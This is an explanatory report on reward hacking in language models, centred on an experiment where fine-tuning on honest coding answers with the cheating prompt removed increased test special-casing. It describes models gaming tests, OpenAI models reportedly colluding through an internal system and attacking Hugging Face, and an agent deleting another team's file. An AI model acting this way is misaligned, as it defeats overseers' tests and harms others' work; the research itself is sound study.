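# Reward hacking despite correct labels

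## What counts as a correct label, and what counts as reward hacking?

Reward hacking is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on a measure of a task without achieving the task's purpose. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells early cases that DeepMind researchers collected. A simulated boat sped in circles picking up bonuses and never finished its race. A simulated claw hovered in front of the ball it was supposed to grab, and the person watching thought it had grabbed the ball. Recent cases are more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them.

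The boat and the claw both benefited from wrong scores. The boat's points did not track its progress in the race, and the human observer approved a grasp that never happened. More accurate scores help, but a model can learn to cheat, or go on cheating, even when every label or reward it received in training was accurate. To explain how, we need to be precise about what an accurate label establishes.

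### A coding task with one wrong test

Suppose a language model has to write a function that counts the vowels in a word, and its prompt includes three tests that the function should pass. "Banana" should give 3, "grid" should give 1 and "queue" should give 3. The third test is wrong because "queue" has four vowels, so a function that counts correctly will fail it. To pass all three, the model has to special-case, which means writing code that returns the expected output for a particular test instead of solving the problem. For example, it could add a line that returns 3 if the word is "queue".

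The share of tests passed is a convenient score for training because a computer can calculate it instantly. It is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. The true reward is the score the designers would give if they inspected the code fully. In this example, they would give 1 to the function that counts vowels and 0 to anything else.

| Response | Proxy reward (share of tests passed) | True reward |
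|---|---|---|
| Counts the vowels in any word | 2/3 | 1 |
| Counts the vowels, but returns 3 for "queue" | 1 | 0 |
| Returns 3 for every word | 2/3 | 0 |

The proxy puts the special-cased function on top, and it ranks the honest function level with one that does no counting at all.

A label is a judgement attached to a training example, such as "this solution is honest" or a score of 1. Labels are correct when they match the true judgement on every example that has one. In the vowel task, correct labels would match the right-hand column of the table. Which labels are correct depends on what the designers meant by the task. If the user had asked for any code that gets three passes, special-casing would follow the instructions, and its correct label would change.

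Developers can use such labels in two main ways. Both change the model's policy, π(*y* | *x*), which gives the probability of each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers select responses they approve of and train the model to reproduce them, which raises π(*y* | *x*) for each selected response. If they keep only honest vowel counters, every training example is good.

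In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward, the average of the rewards weighted by how often the policy produces each response:

J(π) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · R(*x*, *y*), summed over all responses *y*

Suppose the model writes the honest function 80% of the time and the special-cased one 20% of the time. If the reward is the share of tests passed, J is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.73, and it would rise to 1 if the model always special-cased. With the true reward, J is 0.8 and would reach 1 if the model never special-cased, so optimizing it would change the policy in the opposite direction.

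### Two meanings of reward hacking

People use "reward hacking" in two senses, and in the older one, which concerns training, "reward hacking despite correct labels" is a contradiction. The US standards agency NIST, for example, describes reward hacking as the problem of models converging, during reinforcement learning, on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This requires a flaw in the training reward. If the labels are correct, the training reward equals the true reward on every example, so no response in training can earn a high training reward and a low true reward.

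The other sense concerns behaviour, however the model was trained. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) describes it as exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get a favourable outcome without completing the intended task. Neither definition refers to a training reward, so a model that special-cases "queue" for a paying customer is reward hacking under both, even if no flawed test influenced its training. Whether correct labels prevent this is an empirical question.

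From here on, this report uses "reward hacking" in the second sense, to mean behaviour that would score well on a flawed measure of the task without doing what the task was meant to achieve, whether or not anyone used that measure in training. Recent work mostly uses the term this way. The definition is also more practical, because a customer who receives special-cased code has the same problem whatever caused it, and an outside tester can watch what a model does but can rarely inspect the rewards used to train it.

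The second sense is vague, because for almost any bad behaviour one can invent a measure that would reward it. The definition is therefore only useful for measures that somebody might plausibly apply to the task, such as the visible tests or the approval of a hurried user. Telling a hack from an ordinary bug also takes judgement. Efroni notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or on other language models to detect hacks, and that both can be unreliable. To avoid this problem, Efroni's own benchmark has exploits planted in its tasks beforehand, so that a program can check whether a model used one. Anyone who claims to have trained on correct labels faces the same difficulty. A week's work by a coding agent is harder to label correctly than three lines of vowel-counting code, and researchers who claim perfect labels should show how they checked them.

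### The usual explanation

When a deployed model special-cases its tests, most people suspect that it was rewarded for something similar in training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, gave this explanation in its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reinforcement learning finds and strengthens strategies that earn high reward, and cheating is one of them when the reward is flawed. In the vowel task, a developer who rewarded passed tests would be rewarding the model for special-casing, and the model could then do the same on other tasks with broken tests.

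Rogero calls the first half of this, that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat, "almost tautologically true". The survey also cites some evidence from the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models and saw signs of the trend when it compared training with and without a block on cheating. At OpenAI, models exploited an internal software management system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. The attack on Hugging Face followed shortly after. Rogero thinks training had reinforced cooperative exploit-seeking, which is a reasonable reading, although there is no comparison run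 in which OpenAI caught the models early.

The second half, that the habit spreads to new tasks, also has experimental support. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model fine-tuned on fairly harmless hacks went on to commit hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The paper calls this "some evidence" and warns that the model's awareness of being in a test may have affected the result.

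Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its sibling DeepSeek-V3 and, as Rogero reports, associates reinforcement learning after the initial training with higher rates of hacking. This result too fits the usual explanation that flawed rewards cause hacking, but it does not establish them as the cause, because reinforcement learning also changes how a model reasons, and that change may itself affect hacking.

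There is good reason to think flawed rewards cause reward hacking, but it is much less clear that they are the only cause. If they were, labeling every training example correctly would eliminate the problem. In one experiment, however, cheating increased after training on honest answers alone.

### What accurate labels leave open

Accurate labels leave at least three gaps, one of which concerns the reasoning behind an answer. Current language models usually write a reasoning trace, which is text that works towards the final answer. Developers often score only the answer, using an outcome label. Suppose two responses to the vowel task end in the same function, which counts vowels without special-casing any test. In one trace, the model goes straight to a plan for counting vowels. In the other, it writes that the third test looks wrong, considers a special case for "queue", and decides against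 it. An outcome label of 1 is correct for both responses. But when developers train on the second response in full, they make all of its text more likely, including the part about special-casing.

That could be harmful if such thoughts affect what a model does, and there is some reason to think they do. Rogero quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of the reward hacking episodes in the benchmark contained an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. So hacks and reasoning about hacks tend to occur together, but we can't tell from this figure which one causes the other, or how often a model reasons about a hack and then refrains.

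Labels also cover only a sample of cases, drawn from the training distribution, and several different rules can fit that sample equally well even when every label is correct. Suppose the wrong test came last in every training task. A model that had learned to write honest code and a model that had learned to disregard the last test would receive identical labels. If a later task listed the wrong test first, only the second model would special-case it.

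Rogero gives a medical example from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models trained by supervised learning to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia than others, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This kind of failure can happen even when every label is correct, because the hospital did help to predict the diagnosis in the training data. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training cases as well as the intended one did. New cases can also differ from training cases in difficulty. According to Rogero, Thaman found that models that do not hack on standard tasks may do so on harder variants, so the absence of hacking on easy examples is weak evidence about hard ones.

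The last gap arises because reinforcement learning can use far more responses than people have time to read. Developers therefore often train a second network, the reward model, on the labels they have. It learns to predict the reward and then scores unlabelled responses. Even if every human label is right, the reward model may be wrong about a response unlike those it learned from, and the policy will then earn reward for the error.

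Something similar happened at OpenAI, where several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's summary of the company's April 2026 explanation, OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored outputs that mentioned such creatures higher than similar outputs that did not. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which reinforced the habit. The episode shows how an unintended quirk in a reward model can become a habit of the models trained on it, though it does not establish that the underlying labels were accurate.

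These gaps cause trouble in different places. Reinforced reasoning can matter on the training distribution itself, because training strengthens the thought of special-casing on the kind of task where special-casing is possible. An unintended rule that fits every training case mostly causes harm on cases that differ from those. A reward model also errs mainly on unfamiliar inputs, but these can arise even when the prompts stay the same, because training can move the policy towards responses unlike any that people labelled.

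### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The same article puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%.

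The averages don't show how cheating varies between scenarios. A model would score 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than special-casing and similar behavior. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Some of these runs would be better described as carelessness or overreach.

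Results vary between tests. The highest rate in Thaman's benchmark was 13.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), whose term "specification gaming" is a near-synonym for reward hacking, tested frontier models in eight settings and found that all of them exploited their specifications. Researchers also disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two evaluations in which they generally did, each with one model family as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less.

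None of these rates shows why a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that the rate can change without any training, depending on what agents have just read, in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no earlier submissions by teammates to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A low score on Gray Swan's tracker could come from accurate rewards, training aimed at this kind of scenario, or a task that offered little temptation to cheat. A high score is just as ambiguous. To separate the causes, someone would have to train a model on labels known to be correct and measure its cheating before and after.

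## Can training only on honest answers make a model cheat more?

One way to test whether accurate labels prevent cheating is to train a model only on honest answers and measure how often it cheats afterwards. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, and their model cheated more than it had before training. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the increase did not come from unfamiliar tasks.

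The result depends on changing the prompt. The model wrote its honest answers under instructions to cheat if necessary, and the researchers removed those instructions before training. When they left the instructions in, training on the same answers made the model cheat less.

The researchers, who published the work on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, started from METR's explanation that models cheat because training rewarded them for cheating. They thought this was probably right about frontier models, but wanted to know whether cheating always comes from mislabelled training data. If it has other causes, even a perfect cheating detector wouldn't guarantee that a model won't cheat, although those causes might be easier to fix than the detector.

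### Building a training set without cheats

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a set of short coding problems. Like the vowel task, each problem came with one wrong test. In one problem, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three integers, and the wrong test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0.

The researchers first used a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message, to tell GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution to pass incorrect tests" and to warn it that it would get no reward otherwise. The user's message stayed neutral. A language model then classified each response as a cheat if the code special-cased at least one test. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini cheated in 28% of its responses. Most responses were honest even under direct encouragement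 to cheat, so there were plenty of honest ones to choose from.

For each problem, the model wrote ten responses, and the researchers picked one at random from those the judge had passed. They dropped a problem only if all ten responses cheated. This best-of-10 selection keeps the training set from filling up with problems that offer little temptation to cheat. Suppose the model cheats in nine of its ten responses to one problem and in one of ten to another. Keeping every honest response would yield one training example from the first problem and nine from the second, whereas best-of-10 selection yields one from each. The most tempting problems can still drop out. If the model cheats 90% of the time on a problem, the chance that it cheats in all ten responses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

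After more filtering and some checking by hand, the researchers had 146 responses. Each contained a reasoning trace followed by code, and none of the code contained special-casing as far as anyone could tell.

They then used these responses for supervised fine-tuning, in two versions. Let *x* be a problem with its tests, *s* the system prompt that urged special-casing, and *y* a whole response, including its reasoning trace. The original model generated every *y* with the system prompt present, sampling from π₀(*y* | *s*, *x*), and only responses that passed the filter were kept. Ordinary training kept the system prompt and raised the probability π(*y* | *s*, *x*), while recontextualised training removed the prompt and raised π(*y* | *x*). Recontextualised training therefore taught the model to answer a neutral prompt with responses it had written under a prompt more permissive of cheating.

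Recontextualised training is a form of context distillation, in which developers train a model to behave without a prompt as it behaves with one. For example, if careful instructions improve a model's answers, developers can collect those answers and train on them with the instructions deleted, so they don't have to include the instructions every time. The technique would be expected to carry over some influence from the prompt that encouraged cheating, but it was unclear how much, because the researchers had discarded every response in which the model cheated.

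Finally, they tested the models on held-out problems from the same task, both with the urging prompt and without it.

### The effect on cheating

The recontextualised model cheated significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini. The model that went through ordinary training cheated less often than the original, as one would expect after practice on honest answers. Both models trained on identical responses, so the difference in cheating came from the prompt that accompanied them.

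Azarbal and colleagues also repeated both kinds of training with a set of responses that all cheated. This gives four combinations:

| Training responses | Urging prompt kept in training | Urging prompt removed before training |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Less cheating than the original model | More cheating than the original model |
| All cheating | Slightly more cheating than honest responses with the prompt removed | The most cheating of the four |

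In this experiment, training on honest responses produced less cheating than training on cheating responses when the prompt was the same, and this was true in both columns. The researchers drew attention to a comparison in which the prompts differed: honest responses with the prompt removed produced nearly as much cheating as cheating responses with the prompt kept. That comparison is misleading because a model trained on cheating responses to a prompt that asks for cheating is partly learning to follow its system prompt, so it is less likely to cheat when the system prompt is absent. Someone who wanted to train a model to cheat would leave that prompt out.

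This objection doesn't affect the main finding, which rests only on the honest responses in the top row of the table. The same 146 responses lowered cheating with one prompt and raised it with another.

### What the honest answers contained

If all 146 reasoning traces the model wrote before its honest code were full of plans to cheat, few people would be surprised that a model trained on them went on to cheat. The result would be much stranger if the traces looked innocent.

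A language-model judge found that, of the traces from 146 responses, 50% (about 73) mentioned the tests, 32% (about 47) stated an intention to pass them, and 20% (about 29) noted that one of the tests was wrong. The researchers also published ten randomly chosen responses, of which they considered seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

In one suspicious trace, for a problem about finding the smallest of three integers, the model identified the wrong test and wrote that it "could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". It then chose to implement the correct logic first, and its code just returned the minimum. An innocent trace, for a function that adds the digits of a number, consists of steps such as "Loop through each character in the string" and doesn't mention a test. In the borderline case, the model wrote that its solution would pass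 all the tests and then solved the problem normally.

In the other suspicious trace in the sample, the function had to return the largest of three integers, but one test expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model concluded that it should return the first integer in certain cases to satisfy the tests, and said it would write the code that way, but then wrote an ordinary maximum function. It planned to cheat and for some reason didn't, rather than considering cheating and rejecting it. Judged by its outcome, the response is correctly labeled honest, but its reasoning is worse to teach than the reasoning in the previous example, where the model at least chose the correct logic.

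In this experiment, "perfect labels" are accurate about whether a response cheated, not about whether it was good. Another of the ten responses doesn't cheat but gives wrong answers. The problem was to count how many swaps between neighbours it takes to sort a list of 0s and 1s. In its trace, the model correctly worked out that for each 1 it should count the 0s to the right, but its code counts the 0s to the left. Given the list 0, 1, which is already in order, the function returns 1 instead of 0. This is a bug, not special-casing, so the response belongs in a set of answers that don't cheat. But a designer who wanted working code, as in the vowel task, would give it a true reward of 0. A bug like this seems unlikely to teach a model to special-case tests, and the ordinary training run included the same bug and reduced cheating.

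The percentages describe responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote under the urging prompt. Without a matching count for the neutral prompt, we can't tell how much the urging changed the model's reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues say that the traces focused on hacking more than usual. That is very likely given the instructions, but the size of the difference matters if the reasoning caused the extra cheating.

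### Giving the same answers to other models

The researchers considered two explanations. One is that the visible talk about tests taught the model to think about cheating, which led it to cheat. The other is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible sign of it. GPT-4o-mini was in effect learning from a version of itself that was under pressure to cheat, and that version's answers might have carried traces of the pressure that no reader could find.

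To separate these, they fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. They reasoned that subliminal learning requires the two models to share a base model, so a mostly subliminal effect should disappear in these other models.

Recontextualised training increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both cheated a lot to begin with. Every model still cheated more after recontextualised training than after ordinary training on the same answers. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning doesn't fully explain the effect, but they left open the possibility that it contributes in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

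That conclusion seems right, but the test also narrows the main result. Training on honest answers made only two of the four models cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still became more honest when the urging prompt was removed, though less so than if it had stayed. For all four models, training on the same honest answers did less good, or more harm, without the prompt.

The rate at which each model cheated before training may explain the split. A model that already thinks about special-casing on most problems has little to learn from traces that mention it, but it can still learn from the honest code at the end. A model that rarely thinks about special-casing can learn more from the traces. This fits the results, but GPT-4.1 differs from GPT-4o-mini in many ways besides how often it cheats. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model to cheat at different rates, say 10%, 50% and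 90%, and then train each copy on the same honest answers. If the explanation is right, cheating should rise in the copies that started low and fall in the ones that started high.

### Did some cheats slip through?

The training set may have contained some cheats, since a language model did most of the judging. The ordinary training run doesn't fully rule this out. A few missed cheats could do little harm when paired with a prompt that asked for cheating, but more harm when paired with a neutral prompt, so they might produce the pattern in the top row of the table.

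Azarbal found and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. She read many of the responses by hand and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test" to find the ones that needed a closer look. This kind of check is feasible with only 146 short functions, and special-casing is usually easy to see in a function of a few lines. A keyword search could still miss a cheat if the reasoning contained no mention of tests. The researchers released the data and the judge's code, so anyone can look for more.

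A better reply comes from a multiple-choice version of the task, where the researchers had first seen the effect. The model thought the problem through, then chose between a special-cased piece of code and one that wasn't. The researchers knew which option was which, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was a cheat. This also avoids the opposite error, where a judge reads a suspicious trace and marks honest code as a cheat. It would take an unlikely coincidence for missed cheats to produce the effect in one version and something else to produce it in the other.

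The researchers' claim that the training and test cases came from the same distribution is also disputed. The problems came from the same distribution, apart from any that best-of-10 selection dropped, but the responses did not, because the researchers filtered out all the cheats before training and the model was free to cheat in testing. That difference arises whenever developers train only on good examples, and if it has any effect, it should make the model more honest. The claim about distributions is useful for ruling out goal misgeneralisation as the explanation. Every training problem included a wrong test and no training answer special-cased it, so a model that had learned to special-case wrong tests would not fit the training answers.

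### How artificial is the change of prompt?

Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't normally tell a model to cheat, discard the answers that cheat, and train on the rest with the instruction deleted. They say their procedure is "almost certainly not" the reason frontier models cheat today. They were not very surprised that training under a more innocent prompt pushes a model towards cheating, since it makes the model consider cheating more than it otherwise would under that prompt. But they were surprised that this push could outweigh the effect of training only on honest final answers.

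The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a model trained only on honest answers can't become more inclined to cheat. One clear case is enough to refute that claim, but it provides very little evidence about how much of the cheating in current models has this kind of cause. For instance, the experiment would be just as valid if the highest rates on Gray Swan's tracker came entirely from flawed rewards.

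The researchers worry more broadly that some other training procedure might make a model reason more about cheating, and that the model might then cheat more however good the cheating detector was. This would matter in practice only if a procedure encouraged such reasoning without rewarding any cheats and without a deliberate change of prompt, and they don't identify one. However, developers could plausibly train a model on text that it or another model wrote under different conditions. OpenAI did so in the goblin episode, when it fine-tuned new models on the outputs of models that had learned an odd habit. A developer who did the same with outputs from a model under pressure to pass tests, and checked only the final answers, would come fairly close to repeating this experiment.

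Recontextualised training on cheating responses is also useful to researchers who study cheating, because it is an effective way to make models that cheat often. Reversing the change of prompt, by generating responses under a prompt that discourages cheating and training on them under one that permits it, might reduce cheating instead.

### The tests that would settle the cause

The most useful missing experiment would delete the reasoning traces from the 146 responses, fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the code alone, and test it as before. If cheating no longer increased, the traces would be the likely cause of the original increase. If it still increased, the code itself would have to carry some influence of the urging prompt, which would be more worrying because a developer would see nothing wrong in the data. Azarbal agreed that this comparison would be valuable. However, a model trained on code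 alone may stop writing out its reasoning, and that could itself change how much it cheats. Keeping the traces but rewriting them to remove any mention of tests would avoid this problem.

A weaker version would keep only the traces that don't mention tests. When a reader of the post proposed this, Azarbal predicted that halving the number of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The figure for GPT-4o-mini is lower because of the suspicion that it was also learning something subliminally. Both figures are guesses made before any such test, but they are specific enough to make the test worth running. In a later experiment with a similar design, stricter filters on the reasoning reportedly reduced the misaligned behaviour that the data passed on but did not eliminate it. That result would fit either a mixture of the two causes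 or a filter that still let some suspicious reasoning through.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. With many more rounds of training on honest answers, the influence of the honest final code might eventually dominate, and the rate of cheating might fall below where it started. A developer could also follow recontextualised training with ordinary training, in which the model answers neutral prompts and trains on its own honest responses to them. If that quickly removed the extra cheating, the effect would be a minor problem that ordinary training fixes, but if the cheating persisted, developers would have to consider the order in which a model learned things as well as the labels. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version, so any of these tests would be more informative if it also used a different kind of task, several training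 runs and a model that reasons at greater length than GPT-4o-mini.

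## How can rewarding an honest answer strengthen the habit of cheating?

Rewarding an honest answer also reinforces the reasoning trace before it, even when that trace discusses special-casing. That alone doesn't explain why cheating rose in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. Traces that discuss special-casing presumably lead to honest code less often than other traces do, so selecting for honesty should make them rarer. The explanation also depends on the change of prompt and on the model learning the reasoning faster than the honesty.

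### One reward for every word

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward J(π), the sum of π(*y* | *x*) · R(*x*, *y*) over all responses. It does this by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction of adjustment that increases it fastest. Adjusting the parameters changes the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone, so

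∇J = Σ R(*x*, *y*) · ∇π(*y* | *x*)

By a standard rule of calculus, ∇π equals π · ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the responses that the model actually writes:

∇J = the average of R(*x*, *y*) · ∇log π(*y* | *x*), with *y* drawn from π

This is the policy gradient. Each response gets a push upwards in proportion to its score.

A response consists of a trace and then an answer, and its log-probability is the sum of two parts:

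log π(*y* | *x*) = log π(trace | *x*) + log π(answer | *x*, trace)

The reward depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both parts. The first part breaks down into one term for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the same reward multiplies every term. In the vowel task, a sentence in which the model considers a special case for "queue" gets the same weight as the line of code that counts the vowels.

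In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for models that check their own work. They divide the policy into a part that writes attempts and a part that decides whether to keep an attempt or try again. Training multiplies the gradients of both parts by the same number, the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than the average response to the same question. Training therefore makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

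Some algorithms train a second network to estimate how well a half-finished response is going, so they can credit some steps more than others. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, omits this network to save computation and gives every token in a response the same advantage. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) criticise this as a way to avoid working out which steps earned the reward. They cite other research which found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on whether a model reaches the right answer. GRPO doesn't distinguish those sentences from ones that contributed nothing, or from ones that nearly led the model to cheat.

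### Filtering applies the same update

Azarbal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their training involved no reward, but the update is the same as if each honest response had earned one. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives both gradients, and the fine-tuning gradient is the average of ∇log π(*y* | *x*) over the chosen responses. If a grader gives honest responses a reward of 1 and cheats a reward of 0, the cheats drop out of the policy gradient and every honest response has a weight of 1. The same thing happens when developers discard the cheats and fine-tune on the rest.

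*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this connection for a method in which a language model writes out reasoning for many questions and trains on the reasoning that reached the correct answer. Samineni and colleagues argue in the other direction, that GRPO, when answers are simply right or wrong, amounts to repeated fine-tuning on filtered responses, with a negative weight on the wrong ones. The two methods performed comparably in their tests, including on grade-school math problems.

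The equivalence has a condition, which is that the model being trained also wrote the responses, and wrote them to the same prompt. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the source of the data explicit by giving it a separate symbol, μ, and treats ordinary fine-tuning as the case where every kept response has a reward of 1 and μ is fixed. In recontextualised training, μ is the original model under the urging prompt *s*, so the update is

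the average of R(*x*, *y*) · ∇log π(*y* | *x*), with *y* drawn from π₀(*y* | *s*, *x*)

The urging prompt affects which responses enter the average, but the model learns to write them without it.

Zelikman and colleagues did something similar on purpose. When their model failed a question, they showed it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning with the hint removed. The model improved faster because it learned to produce that kind of reasoning without a hint. Azarbal and colleagues also generated reasoning with a hint and trained on it without the hint, but their hint encouraged cheating.

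### An example with invented numbers

Let *z* stand for reasoning about how to pass the tests. Suppose the model cheats in half of the responses that contain *z* and in none of the others. Suppose also that *z* appears in 10% of responses to the neutral prompt and 60% of responses to the urging prompt. These numbers are invented, but the resulting 30% cheating rate under the urging prompt is close to the 28% that Azarbal and colleagues measured.

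| | Responses with *z* | Cheating when *z* is present | Cheating overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Urging prompt, before training | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Honest answers selected for training | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral prompt, after recontextualised training | 43% | 25% | 11% |

The 43% comes from removing the cheats. Under the urging prompt, 30% of all responses are honest and contain *z*, and another 40% are honest without it. Removing the cheats leaves only this 70%, so the share containing *z* becomes 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this step in general form. Training only on correct samples means copying the policy that generated them, with the incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities divided by the success rate.

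Filtering reduced the amount of *z* from 60% to 43%. If the model had written its answers under the neutral prompt, filtering would have reduced *z* from 10% to about 5% (0.05/0.95). Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning which leads to correct answers is better than reasoning which doesn't, and in this example that is true under either prompt. But the reasoning that passes the filter under the urging prompt is still much worse than unfiltered reasoning under the neutral one.

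A developer could correct for this by weighting each honest response by its probability under the neutral prompt divided by its probability under the urging prompt. Responses with *z* would get a weight of 0.1/0.6, or one-sixth, and responses without it would get 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The weighted share of *z* would then be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), which is the same 5% that the neutral prompt would have given. GRPO includes a similar ratio to correct for small differences between the model that wrote a response and the model being updated. Recontextualised training has no such correction for the change of prompt, so the urging prompt's influence on the reasoning remains in the data.

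The last row of the table also assumes that the model learns to produce *z* as often as it appears in the training data, and that the model becomes half as likely to cheat when *z* is present. Cheating under the neutral prompt then rises from 5% to 0.43 × 0.25, or about 11%. If the developer had kept the urging prompt during training, the same data and the same amount of learning would have lowered cheating under that prompt from 30% to 11%.

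Whether cheating rises depends on how much more common *z* becomes and how much the chance of cheating when *z* is present falls. Here *z* became about 4.3 times as common and that chance halved, so cheating roughly doubled. To keep cheating at its original rate, training would have to reduce the chance from 0.5 to 0.05/0.43, or about 0.12. If the chance fell below that, recontextualised training on these answers would make the model more honest than it was before.

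A model that already reasons about the tests 90% of the time starts out cheating in 45% of its responses. Training on the same data lowers that to the same 11%. With these assumptions, cheating rises in any model that initially produces *z* in fewer than about 21% of its responses and falls in any model that starts above that. The same answers could therefore raise cheating in GPT-4o and lower it in the GPT-4.1 models.

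The example oversimplifies. Models also cheat without saying so, and Thaman found no explicit rationale in 28% of reward hacking episodes. *z* also covers several kinds of reasoning that probably have different effects. In one published trace, for a function that computes the length of a vector, GPT-4o-mini noticed that an expected result was wrong and decided to focus on passing the other two tests. In another, about validating dates, it wrote that the function must handle special cases explicitly to pass the tests, then wrote a correct function anyway. Learning to set a wrong test aside, as the model did in the vector trace, might be good, but the date trace contains a plan to cheat and no sign that the model changed its mind.

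### Why the honest answers don't win

A model that fitted the honest data perfectly would never cheat. It would produce *z* in 43% of its responses and always follow it with honest code, because the training data contains no example of *z* followed by a cheat. The increase in cheating therefore depends on incomplete learning, in which training makes *z* more common under the neutral prompt before it teaches the model to follow *z* with honest code.

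One plausible reason learning happens in that order is that language models have a strong tendency to write answers that match their reasoning but, as a commenter on the experiment suggested, a much weaker tendency to start with any particular reasoning. A few examples could then be enough to change how a reasoning trace begins, but not enough to stop a model that plans a special case from writing one.

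Length may matter too. Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly trains the long stretches of text in which a model works on an attempt, and does very little to train the short decisions between attempts. A response might contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning and code, but only a handful determine whether the model special-cases. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned models on examples of self-correction. The models learned to write phrases such as "Let me recheck" but not to act on them, and they turned a wrong answer into a right one only 3–5% of the time, whatever share of the examples contained corrections.

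This supports the idea that fine-tuning teaches reasoning more readily than decisions. But if models can learn to talk about checking their work without doing it, they could also learn to talk about special-casing without doing it, and then *z* would be harmless. The extra cheating suggests that at least some of the new reasoning affected the code. Reasoning about special-casing may affect the code more than reasoning about checking does because a model can special-case a test as soon as it thinks of doing so, but must find a mistake before it can correct it.

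If incomplete learning explains the effect, more training on the same answers should reverse it. Cheating would rise at first as *z* spread, then fall as the model learned to follow *z* with honest code. With only 146 responses, the model might memorise them before it learned anything general, so the test would need a larger set of responses. Azarbal and colleagues did not report results for different lengths of training, and nobody seems to have published this test since.

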